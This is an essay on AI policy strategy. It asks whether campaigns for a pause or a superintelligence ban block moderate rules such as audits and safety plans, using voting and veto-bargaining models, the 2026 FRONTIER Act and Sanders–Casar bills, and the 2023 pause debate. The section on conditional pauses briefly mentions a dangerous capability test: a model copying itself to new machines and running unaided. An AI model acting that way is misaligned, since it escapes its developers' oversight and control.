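# Coordination problems in AI pause campaigns: does asking for a pause block other policy demands?

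## The pause demand and the demands it competes with

Some campaigners who worry about advanced AI make a pause demand, calling on governments and companies to stop training or developing the most advanced systems for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Others make moderate demands, which let development continue under rules, such as requiring developers to publish safety plans, admit outside auditors and report accidents. The two camps overlap and mostly share the same fears, but they disagree about how the pause demand affects the moderate ones. Critics of pause campaigns make the blocking claim, that governments become less likely to pass moderate rules once they have refused a pause. Defenders reply that the pause demand makes moderate demands easier to win or has no effect on them.

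In autumn 2026 the US Congress had both kinds of demand before it. On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human thinking across many fields. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

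If the ban fails, a House member who was leaning towards audits might come to see every AI rule as a step towards a ban, or might instead support the audit bill as the safe way to do something. The fate of the audit bill would not by itself show which had happened, because the bill could easily fail for reasons unrelated to the ban. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the ban long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress where members had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules.

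### Forms of the pause demand

At least six proposals are called a pause or something similar, and they differ considerably in what they would stop and whose consent they need.

The best-known pause demand comes from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that products already on the market and most AI research would continue. Only a very small pool of developers could train such systems, and a rule could identify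 the relevant training runs by the amount of computation they used. Simultaneous agreement among a handful of companies would therefore have been enough.

An indefinite global pause would stop frontier training (the training of the most capable models) everywhere until developers knew how to make such systems safe. Every government with a serious AI industry, above all the United States and China, would have to agree to the pause and let others verify its compliance. The limit on training computation would also have to fall over time, because chips and training methods improve, and a fixed limit would allow more capable systems each year.

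Under a conditional pause, development continues until a model passes a test for some dangerous ability, such as copying itself to new machines and running there unaided. Development then halts until the developer can show that the danger is under control. Because this version may not stop any current work when it takes effect, it ought to meet less resistance than an immediate pause, but it requires agreement on the test as well as on the principle. A company can adopt a conditional pause alone, and several have made promises of this kind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, along with a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023.

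Company heads have also said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Sanders cited two such offers in the preamble to another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Some protesters ask the companies to turn such remarks into formal commitments. These offers do not stop any development while each party waits for the others, so someone has to get them to act together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had already written that the laboratories would probably like a pause themselves but might feel competitive pressure to keep training.

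A ban on superintelligence targets systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. The 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* set two conditions for lifting such a ban: broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

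How much a ban on superintelligence would stop depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas press reports later that month described only systems that exceed it. Many companies openly aim to build human-level AI, and a ban that included systems matching human performance would stop them sooner. Congress and the president could enact either version for the United States, but they could not bind China. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

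The last form, a moratorium on data centers, restricts construction rather than the models themselves. Sanders's bill of March 2026 would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed laws on, among other things, federal review of AI products before release, job losses, electricity bills and the right of local communities to refuse a project. Training in existing data centers would continue, so the moratorium would limit future training without pausing current training. It needs approval only from Congress and the president, though Sanders also tried to influence other countries by barring exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. It may also attract people who don't care about the other forms, since a voter with no opinion about superintelligence can still object to a higher electricity bill.

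### The moderate demands

The smaller demands that come up most often are these:

- Published information about models, often in the form of "model cards", which describe what a system can do and how its developer tested it.
- Published safety plans, also called risk-management frameworks, in which a developer sets out the severe risks it is watching for and what it will do about them.
- Incident reports, which a developer sends to the government when something goes seriously wrong.
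- Independent audits, in which outsiders check the developer's claims. In the FRONTIER Act the government would license the organizations that do this for the very largest developers.
- Approval before release, the strictest of the group, under which a regulator has to clear a model before the public can use it.
- Liability for harm that AI causes, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and watermarks that help people tell synthetic material from real.

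A company can adopt the first few of these by itself. A single state legislature can require them of developers that do business there, and California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier models. Audits and approvals also need somebody to license the auditors or staff the regulator. Unlike the demands on the list, a global pause needs the consent of foreign governments. These additional parties who can refuse probably explain much of why people expect governments to reject a pause but grant an audit.

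Some proposals combine a pause with more moderate demands. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for audits, liability, tracking of computing power, watermarking and new regulators alongside the pause. Sanders and Casar attached an approval system to their ban. The FRONTIER Act is a moderate bill, but according to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which amounts to a conditional pause. When a mixed bill fails, the result does not show which demand lost it votes.

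### Who asks for what

PauseAI, an international volunteer network, asks for a global pause by treaty. An organizer told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the network's American branch welcomes anyone worried about AI, whatever their reason, provided they agree with the proposed solutions. The network forbids its members to break the law. The group Stop AI campaigns against building superintelligence at all. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence.

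The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, is harder to classify. It wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with outside experts and published the 2025 statement, but it has also supported the EU's AI Act and other measures that let development continue. A legislator may therefore hear both demands from it.

Moderate groups tend to work more with officials and companies than with crowds. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and thanked its sponsors for taking suggestions from across the field. Developers ask for some of the same things. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure, transparency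 and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, these demands start from a much better position than a pause does, with support that a pause campaign could damage.

### What the signatories of 2023 expected

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found that almost none of their respondents had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause with much hope of getting one. For a course at MIT, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. No signatory they spoke to had strong confidence that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of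 the letter and signed anyway.

They signed mostly to draw attention. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would, so he signed to highlight the risks. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted the public to start paying attention. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, but for most the six-month figure was a way of saying so.

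This is thin evidence, as the two researchers acknowledged. About a quarter of the people they wrote to responded, MIT was over-represented, and nobody in the sample had declined to sign. The paper was not peer-reviewed. Struckman and Kupiec also collected the answers some weeks after the letter was published, when no major laboratory had announced a pause, so respondents who had hoped for one may have remembered hoping for less than they did.

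What the drafters wrote at the time partly supports this, though. In its answers of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" was that the companies would stop and coordinate, so it did want the pause. But it also wrote that the wider reforms would take longer than six months and that the proposal could help "channel the political will" towards them. It already counted as progress that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics.

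The harm a refusal does depends on why campaigners asked for a pause, so their aim matters a great deal to the blocking claim. Campaigners who want the pause itself lose when a government refuses it, and if the blocking claim is true, they also make the next demand harder to win. Those who want a debate can get one even if the government refuses the pause. They would fail if nobody responded, and any harm to later demands would come from the debate itself, for example if people came to see AI safety as a cause for extremists. A third group may want a later, smaller demand to look mild. For them, a refusal is part of a technique psychologists call door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. This requires someone to make the smaller request to the same people reasonably soon.

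Some refusals are also firmer than others. After the 2023 letter, laboratories kept training and governments imposed no moratorium, but nobody in Congress had to vote on it. A roll-call vote against a ban would be a firmer refusal because it would put each member's position on record. A bill that dies in committee falls somewhere between the two. Evidence about one kind of refusal may not apply to the others.

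### Four terms for the argument

Sequencing is the order in which a movement makes its demands, larger first or smaller first. The American demands do not seem to have followed a plan. The open letter came in March 2023, the data center moratorium in March 2026, the audit bill that July and the superintelligence ban that September, and they came from different people with different aims. Because the audit bill followed two of these demands and preceded a third, anyone using it to test the blocking claim has to specify which demand's refusal is supposed to have blocked it.

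The pivotal legislator is the lawmaker whose vote decides whether a bill passes. If the members of the House were lined up from most to least willing to regulate AI, the 218th would decide, assuming all 435 seats are filled and everyone votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the 60th senator decides. If the president vetoes the bill, its supporters need two thirds of each chamber. A pause campaign can please some legislators and anger others without changing the outcome if none of them is near the deciding position. The claim that asking for a pause blocks other policies therefore depends on the campaign affecting a legislator who is.

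The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can back in public without seeming extreme. It can move even if nobody's private opinions change, because it depends on how risky it is to voice them. The first reactions to the Sanders and Casar bill show that such a shift is hard to see as it happens. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that his group favored "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. The bill's ban may have made his position look moderate, or it may have forced him to spend his statement distancing himself from it, and his words are consistent with both.

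Moderate demands can lose support over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Saxena. A group that likes audits may still oppose the bill to keep the state laws, and a legislator from one of those states may vote against it for the same reason, whether or not anyone had asked for a pause.

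## How a refused demand could make the next one harder

Researchers studying what a legislature will accept often start from a model of school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) described districts where an official proposes next year's spending and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level the law has already set. The official, whom they called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget he can get. Only he can put a proposal on the ballot, so residents who would prefer an amount in between have to choose between his figure and the fallback.

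The same model can place AI rules on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a halt to development). Suppose the pivotal legislator's ideal is 3, such as published safety plans and incident reports, and she dislikes a law more the further it lies from 3 in either direction. Having no rules leaves her 3 steps from her ideal, so she will vote for anything up to 6, which is equally far on the other side, and against anything stricter. A halt fails because it is 7 steps from her ideal, while audits, at 5, are only 2 steps away and pass.

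Suppose campaigners ask for the halt first and lose. The law is still at 0 and the legislator's ideal is still 3, so audits pass exactly as they would have if nobody had mentioned a halt. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review a proof by the political scientist David Primo that the setter makes the same offer however many rounds of voting there are, as long as everyone knows what everyone else wants. The legislator can't get something milder by rejecting audits, because the setter knows she prefers audits to nothing and can offer them again.

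In this model, a refused demand does not block the next one, so anyone who claims that blocking happens has to say what the refusal changes. It could change the policy the legislator most prefers, her beliefs about where audits lead, or what she gains from her vote besides the policy. It could also change whether a vote takes place or who casts the deciding vote.

In the model, starting small can make later demands harder to win. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, as long as the fall-back lies below what the median voter wants, raising it never helps the setter and usually hurts him. Suppose campaigners first win published safety plans alone, at 2 on the AI scale. Rejecting the next bill now leaves the legislator only 1 step below her ideal of 3, so she will accept nothing above 4, and audits at 5 fail. This result depends on her ideal staying at 3, but people who recommend small first steps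 usually expect those steps to change it.

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out sequences of votes, vote trading and uncertainty about what voters want. A setter who knew the legislator's ideal and wanted the strictest law possible would propose 6 rather than a halt. When campaigners ask for a halt and lose, they either misjudged the legislator or wanted something other than the bill's passage.

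### What a request reveals about the asker

A legislator may treat a pause demand as information about what supporters of audits really want. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described this kind of reasoning in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), a study of cases where one decision raises the chance that other people will later make a more drastic one. He wrote that most voters don't have time to work out where a modest law might lead, so they may oppose modest proposals from groups that they know want drastic ones, unless the modest proposal is clearly very good. He called this rule of thumb the "ad hominem heuristic" and thought it was often rational, although it could sour public debate. It may also cause a law that most people would like to fail because some of them fear the next one.

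A numerical example shows how this could change a vote. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the group lobbying her for audits is using them to bring about a halt, and she assumes that such a group would succeed. On the scale above, audits alone are worth +1 to her, because they move the law from 3 steps away from her preferred policy to 2. A halt is worth −4, because it would leave the law 7 steps away. The expected value of voting yes is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5, so she votes for audits.

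Then the group asks for a pause. Suppose that groups using audits as a step to a halt ask for one with probability 0.8, and that other groups, which may only want attention, ask with probability 0.2. Out of 100 groups like this one, 10 are using audits as a step to a halt, and 8 of those ask for a pause. Of the other 90, 18 ask. So 8 of the 26 groups that ask want audits to lead to a halt, and her estimate of the chance that this group does rises from 10% to 31%. The expected value of the same audit bill is now 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 4, or about −0.5, so she votes against it.

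Her vote changes once her suspicion passes 20%. If she had started at 3%, the same request would have raised it only to 11%, and she would still have voted for audits. If a group had the chance to ask for a pause and didn't, her suspicion would fall from 10% to about 3%, which gives moderate groups a reason to avoid the subject.

The effect disappears if she can tell the groups apart. Suppose PauseAI asks for the pause and Fathom asks for the audits, and she knows that neither speaks for the other. Her estimate for Fathom stays at 10%, and the audit bill is still worth +0.5 to her. The danger is greater for an organization like the Future of Life Institute, which makes both kinds of demand, and for any group dealing with a legislator who treats everyone worried about AI as a single group. She also learns nothing from the request if groups that want only audits ask for a pause just as often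 as other groups do. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many people sign pause letters without expecting a pause, and a legislator who knows this should infer less from a signature.

Her fear makes sense only if audits can also lead to a halt. The halt would still need the pivotal legislator's vote, and if her ideal is still 3 she will refuse it again. Volokh conceded that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and each like a law less the further it lies from a single ideal. Where those conditions don't hold, he found several ways for a first law to change the second vote. It can make the second law cheaper to enforce, as when police could use a gun register to find out whose houses to search. It can also persuade people that such regulation is proper, since many take existing law as a guide to what is right. Audits could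 plausibly make a halt easier to enforce, because the government would learn who was training which models. The FRONTIER Act offers a shorter route, with a clause that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model without another vote in Congress. A legislator who liked audits and feared a halt could try to strike that clause instead of voting against the bill.

In this example, the pause demand makes the legislator less willing to vote for audits, and its refusal may partly reverse that. If the House rejects a ban by a wide margin, she learns that a halt has few votes, even if the group asking for audits wants one. Suppose this halves the chance that such a group would succeed in getting a halt. The danger then falls from 31% to about 15%, the expected value of the audit bill rises back to about +0.2, and she votes for it again. A pending pause demand could therefore harm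 the audit bill's chances more than one the House has already voted down.

A heavy defeat can also hurt audits by making the whole movement look weak. Volokh argued that legislators rarely know how much a movement can hurt them if they oppose it, so they guess from its recent record. He cited a history of Prohibition according to which New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923 greatly encouraged Prohibition's opponents, because it was their first victory over a movement that had seemed invincible. If the House rejected a ban on superintelligence by a wide margin, a member who had supported audits mainly to avoid a fight with AI safety groups might decide that she had nothing to fear from them. The same defeat would reassure a member who liked audits but worried about a halt, so its overall effect depends on why the members with the deciding votes supported audits. A bill that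 died quietly in committee would probably have little effect on either kind of member.

Volokh suggested that legislators could avoid such inferences by passing bills in which both sides win and lose something, so that neither looks like the winner. The FRONTIER Act is roughly this kind of bill, because developers would accept audits in exchange for escaping the state laws.

### Time, blame, money and false alarms

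A refused demand can also hurt an audit bill by taking up legislative time, even if it changes no one's opinion of audits. Legislatures have far too little time to consider every bill, and *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2004) examines how governments decide which problems come first. Suppose the audit bill has a 50% chance of reaching a vote and an 80% chance of passing if it does, which gives it a 40% chance overall. If a fight over a ban takes up the committee's autumn and cuts the chance of a vote to 40%, the overall chance drops to 32%.

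This can happen only if the two bills compete for the same slot and the ban uses it. A ban that the House leadership never schedules takes up almost no time. An audit bill would be in more danger if its own first attempt failed. Cameron and McCarty describe minor bills as "brittle", meaning they seldom get back on the agenda after one refusal, whereas major bills with powerful backers often return. An audit bill that large developers support may be less brittle than most.

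Some legislators may gain by condemning the pause. Cameron and McCarty review a model of "blame-game" vetoes, in which Congress sends the president a popular bill that he is sure to veto, to show voters how far his views are from theirs. The model predicts more of these vetoes in election years and a fall in the president's popularity afterwards, and the two political scientists who built it found such a fall in approval ratings. An opponent of AI rules could likewise schedule a vote on a ban to make its supporters look extreme. Members who had denounced the ban might then find it awkward to vote for audits.

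The tactic works only if voters dislike the idea of a pause and think audits are much the same thing. The congressional elections of November 2026 gave little sign that attacking AI regulation wins votes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned against data centers and the AI industry won in Texas and Ohio. It quotes Alex Bores, a former New York legislator who had lost a congressional primary that June, calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". However, a strong national swing also helped the winners, and attacking AI companies is not the same as backing a pause. Supporters of a pause can also try to make their opponents look bad to voters. Sanders and Casar might welcome a vote they were sure to lose if it forced their opponents to side publicly with the companies.

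A sweeping demand might also frighten an industry into building a political organization, which then stays and fights smaller rules. Volokh observed that movements rarely disband after they win. They have paid staff, press contacts and donors, and they look for something else to do. An industry lobby that had defeated a pause would have the same reasons to carry on.

Leading the Future looks at first like a lobby of this kind. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 as the head of a $100 million network, and its leaders warned of a "vast force" trying to slow AI deployment, Fortune (2025) reported. The group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by the following April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It has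 also said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The AI industry's choice of targets suggests that something other than the pause demand brought in the money. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the industry's record spending to its wish to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The most expensive fight was over Bores, who had written a bill to regulate AI in New York, which is a moderate demand. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to UA.News. Together, Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*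 (2026), which summarizes figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026). If one state's regulation bill could draw that much money, the industry would probably have organized without any pause demand, though fear of a pause may have made some donors more generous.

The money may even have helped the cause it was meant to defeat. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Bores later said much the same of the spending against him. Most of the Republicans with AI super PAC backing lost in November, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is weak evidence that the spending failed, because only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Public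 First had backed some of the losing Republicans. Leading the Future had concentrated on the primaries, and Bores lost his primary.

People who demand a pause usually warn of what may happen without one. If the government refuses and the next few years pass without the harm they warned of, a legislator may also discount the next warning, even if it comes from supporters of audits. This effect depends on the refusal, because quiet years after a pause would not show that the warning had been wrong.

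How much a legislator should discount campaigners' warnings after a quiet period depends on what they predicted. If she initially thought there was a 30% chance that they were right, and they had said that disaster was 90% likely within two years, two years without one should lower her estimate to about 4%. If they had put the chance of disaster at 20%, her estimate should fall only to about 26%. The 2023 letter proposed a length for the pause but gave no date for a disaster, so the quiet period that followed should have done little damage to its signatories' credibility. A legislator who remembers only that many famous people sounded alarmed may judge them more harshly. A serious accident soon after a refusal would raise their credibility, and audits might then pass quickly.

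### How a refusal could help

Audits may look milder next to a halt than they do alone. In the model, this contrast effect would be a shift in the legislator's ideal. The shift changes nothing in the original example, where she already votes for audits, but it could get a stricter rule passed. Suppose a bill requiring approval before release sits at 7, just outside her range. If talk of a halt moves her ideal from 3 to 3.5, she will accept anything up to 7, because her limit moves twice as far as her ideal, and the approval bill passes. The effect occurs only if she judges a bill against the other proposals she has heard, rather than by its own costs and benefits.

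Door-in-the-face could also work on her, because campaigners who drop their demand for a halt and ask for audits have made a concession, and many people feel some pressure to make one in return. Psychologists have tested both contrast and concession in experiments, mostly with much smaller requests. The concession has to come from the group that made the first request, so PauseAI would gain nothing from this effect unless it came back to ask for audits itself.

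Through agenda-setting, one demand can gain committee time for another, the opposite of the scarce-time mechanism. If debate over a ban leads a committee to take up AI when it had not planned to, the audit bill's chance of reaching a vote might rise from 50% to 60%, and its overall chance from 40% to 48%. The superintelligence ban can have had only a limited effect of this kind in 2026, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had introduced their bill two months before it. The 2023 letter or the data center moratorium could have helped put audits on the agenda.

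Refusals can also lead to revised offers. *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron, 2000) uses game theory and the historical record to argue that US presidents regularly win concessions from a hostile Congress through vetoes and veto threats. According to an online summary of the book, *Cameron: Veto bargaining*, Cameron found that Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get audits after being refused a pause, but the figure leaves out the bills that Congress never passed again, which are the cases the blocking claim is about.

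Cameron and McCarty work through an example of this haggling that closely fits the AI scale if their numbers are multiplied by ten. A proposer wants a halt, at 10, but does not know which of two legislators he faces. The reluctant one has an ideal of 2.5 and accepts anything up to 5. The willing one has an ideal of 6 and would accept even a halt, because a halt is 4 steps from her ideal and having no rules is 6 steps away. The proposer asks for a halt. If the legislator refuses, he concludes that she is the reluctant one and offers audits, at 5, which she accepts.

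The plan works only if the willing legislator accepts the halt at once, although she would much prefer audits, which are 1 step from her ideal. Suppose talks might break down after a refusal, so that no second bill ever comes. If she refuses, she ends up 1 step from her ideal if the second bill comes and 6 steps away if it doesn't, whereas accepting the halt leaves her 4 steps away for certain. She therefore accepts only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60%. At exactly 60%, the proposer does better by opening with a halt than with audits as long as he thinks the legislator is no more than 62.5% likely to be the reluctant one.

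In this example, opening with a demand for a halt helps campaigners only when a refusal would probably leave them with nothing. That is very close to what critics mean by blocking, so critics and defenders could both be partly right. A refusal would put audits at risk, and that risk would give a willing legislator her reason to accept the halt. A campaigner who mainly wants audits should ask for audits, since both legislators would accept them straight away.

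Cameron and McCarty report that concessions still follow refusals when there are many possible types of legislator instead of two. Some legislators then refuse bills they prefer to the status quo, hoping for a milder one. In AI policy, this could produce an audit law that passes on time but lacks much of its original content, and a count of bills passed and failed would not show that anything had been blocked.

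Longer bargaining does not settle whether to start with a large or small demand. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models a proposer who can keep making offers indefinitely to someone who can refuse them, such as the median member of a committee. When both sides are patient, one possible outcome is that the proposer starts high and softens so quickly that the committee member gets roughly what she wanted, unless her views are extreme.

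In another outcome, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging, the proposer starts low. Suppose a reluctant legislator has an ideal of 4 and a willing one has an ideal of 6, and the proposer opens just below 2. The reluctant legislator accepts because she expects every later demand to be for a halt, which she likes less than no rules. The willing one refuses because she slightly prefers a halt in the next round to a law that weak. The proposer learns from her refusal that she is the willing one, so he asks for the halt and gets it. With these numbers, leapfrogging is better for the proposer than a single bill at 8, which both legislators would accept, if the chance of facing the willing one is above 75%. It relies on legislators who vote down a weak rule because they want a strong one, and such legislators are probably not common in Congress. Ali and colleagues treat the choice between such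 outcomes as a matter of bargainers' shared norms.

In all these bargaining models, a single proposer learns from a refusal and then writes the next offer. In AI policy, the people who ask for a halt are mostly not the people who draft audit bills, so revised offers depend on how well allied groups coordinate.

### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

Elections make all these effects harder to see. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress in November 2026. If the pivotal legislator's ideal moves from 3 to 4 as a result, her limit rises from 6 to 8, and stricter bills could pass regardless of what happened to the superintelligence ban. To measure these effects, it is therefore better to follow the same legislators over time, or to compare similar legislatures that did and did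 not face a pause demand.

| Mechanism | Effect on audits | What it needs | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the asker | Harder | Lawmakers cannot tell the groups apart and believe audits could lead to a halt | Members turn against audit bills from groups that asked for a pause, but not against similar bills from other groups |
| Apparent weakness | Harder | A public, lopsided defeat, and members who backed audits to avoid a fight | Support for audits drops after a heavy defeat but not after a narrow one |
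| Scarce legislative time | Harder | Both bills compete for the same slot | A committee postpones its work on audits to deal with a ban, while members' views of audits stay the same |
| Condemnation | Harder | Voters dislike a pause and see audits as similar | Members who denounced a ban later oppose audits more often than members with similar records who kept quiet |
| Lasting opposition | Harder | The pause demand itself brings in money or members | Donors give because of the pause demand, and the same organization later fights audits |
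| False alarm | Harder | A warning with a date or a high probability, followed by quiet years | Members who cited the warning in favor of rules stop doing so once the date has passed |
| Contrast | Easier | Members judge bills by comparison with other proposals | Support for audits or stricter rules rises after a pause demand, even one from an unrelated group |
| Concession | Easier | The same group makes both requests to the same members within a short time | Support rises only when the group that asked for the pause also asks for the audits |
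| Agenda-setting | Easier | The committee would otherwise have ignored AI | Hearings on audits begin soon after a pause demand, and earlier than in similar legislatures without one |
| Repeated bargaining | Easier | A proposer who learns from the refusal and can try again | The sponsors of a refused bill return with a milder text and gain votes |

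## What AI policy advocates and their critics have argued

Most people who have argued over whether demanding a pause hurts more moderate demands either campaign for AI rules or advise campaigners. They know things that a model of voting leaves out, such as what lawmakers tell them in private. But they also need donors and colleagues to believe in their approach, and none of them can know what would have happened if they had asked for something else.

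Campaigners' accounts of their own successes also need checking. After a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI reported that people who came because of AI's present harms had arrived at the demand for a pause on their own in the closing discussion. An attendee replied that nobody had converged on anything, and that the organizing groups had agreed on the demand before the march. Campaigners' testimony is good evidence of what they intend and which objections they meet, but much weaker evidence of how they change other people's minds.

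### The debate of 2023

In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Nearly all participants thought AI could be very dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause would be. The organizers found nobody to defend the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise, and that people had signed it to show support for one of the positions it fell between. This fits what Struckman and Kupiec heard from signatories.

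One participant, David Manheim, concluded that many opponents of a pause had been arguing against something its supporters weren't proposing. If people who had thought about AI for years misread the demand, a legislator who spends only an hour on it probably will too.

The following month the researcher Stephen Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, advised campaigners to learn from people who stop housebuilding, who usually say they want affordable houses, or ones that spare wildlife, rather than no houses. His main example was the Campaign to Protect Rural England, whose work in the 1940s helped shape a planning system that grants permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions. He suggested that AI campaigners could ask for a similar system for new models, in which companies would have to prove their models safe through measures such as independent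 audits and public risk reports. He thought this would be "harder to argue against" than a halt and closer to what most worried people wanted, since they hoped to enjoy AI's benefits.

Clare argues that moderate demands are easier to win, not that asking for a pause blocks them. This argument counts against pause campaigns only if they use up money, volunteers or attention that would otherwise have gone to moderate campaigns.

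Some of Clare's readers doubted his comparison with housebuilding, because builders are much less powerful than AI companies and no government fears falling behind China in housebuilding. Another reader pointed out that if nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, a rule requiring proof is a pause in practice. The companies would then have as much reason to fight Clare's planning system as to fight a moratorium, once they understood what it required.

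An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory preferred a conditional pause. Almost anyone can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so people argue instead about which systems qualify. The more closely the trigger for a pause matches obvious harm, the fewer people object. The researcher also expected people to become more willing to pause as more capable models showed clearer signs of danger.

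The same researcher opposed stirring up public pressure for a pause. The public would probably ask for the simplest version, and companies would then put their effort into safety work that looked good. Lawmakers might also choose measures that looked good, as they arguably did when they banned plastic straws. In one hypothetical case, the public turns against a common method of training models on human ratings, lawmakers burden it with rules, and companies switch to something more dangerous. Controversy might also leave the parties deadlocked over measures they would have passed quietly. Deadlock would block those measures outright, whereas the researcher's other concern was that rules would pass but do little good. The researcher was unsure how large most of these effects would be, and had an employer with a stake in the answer.

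Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, favored a pause but was less keen to campaign for one. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once, but that a campaign might produce only a partial pause. Rules might apply in only some countries, or might limit large training runs while chips and training methods kept improving. When such a pause ended, AI development could jump ahead, and the public might believe the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

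He put more hope in responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise a conditional pause. People who disagreed about how large or how near the dangers were could all support such a promise. Even so, he did not want to hinder more ambitious measures. He published his views partly because, if support for a full pause turned out to be wider than he thought, others might mistake his silence for opposition.

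Astral Codex Ten reported that Holly Elmore, who was leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, wanted campaigners to ask the public directly for an indefinite global pause. She argued that most people understand "pause AI" immediately, while "regulate AI" can mean many incompatible things and "align AI" needs a long explanation. She also argued that the demand would make companies prove that their systems were safe, instead of leaving critics to prove them dangerous. Once the public expected that proof, she thought, licensing and monitoring would be easier to win too.

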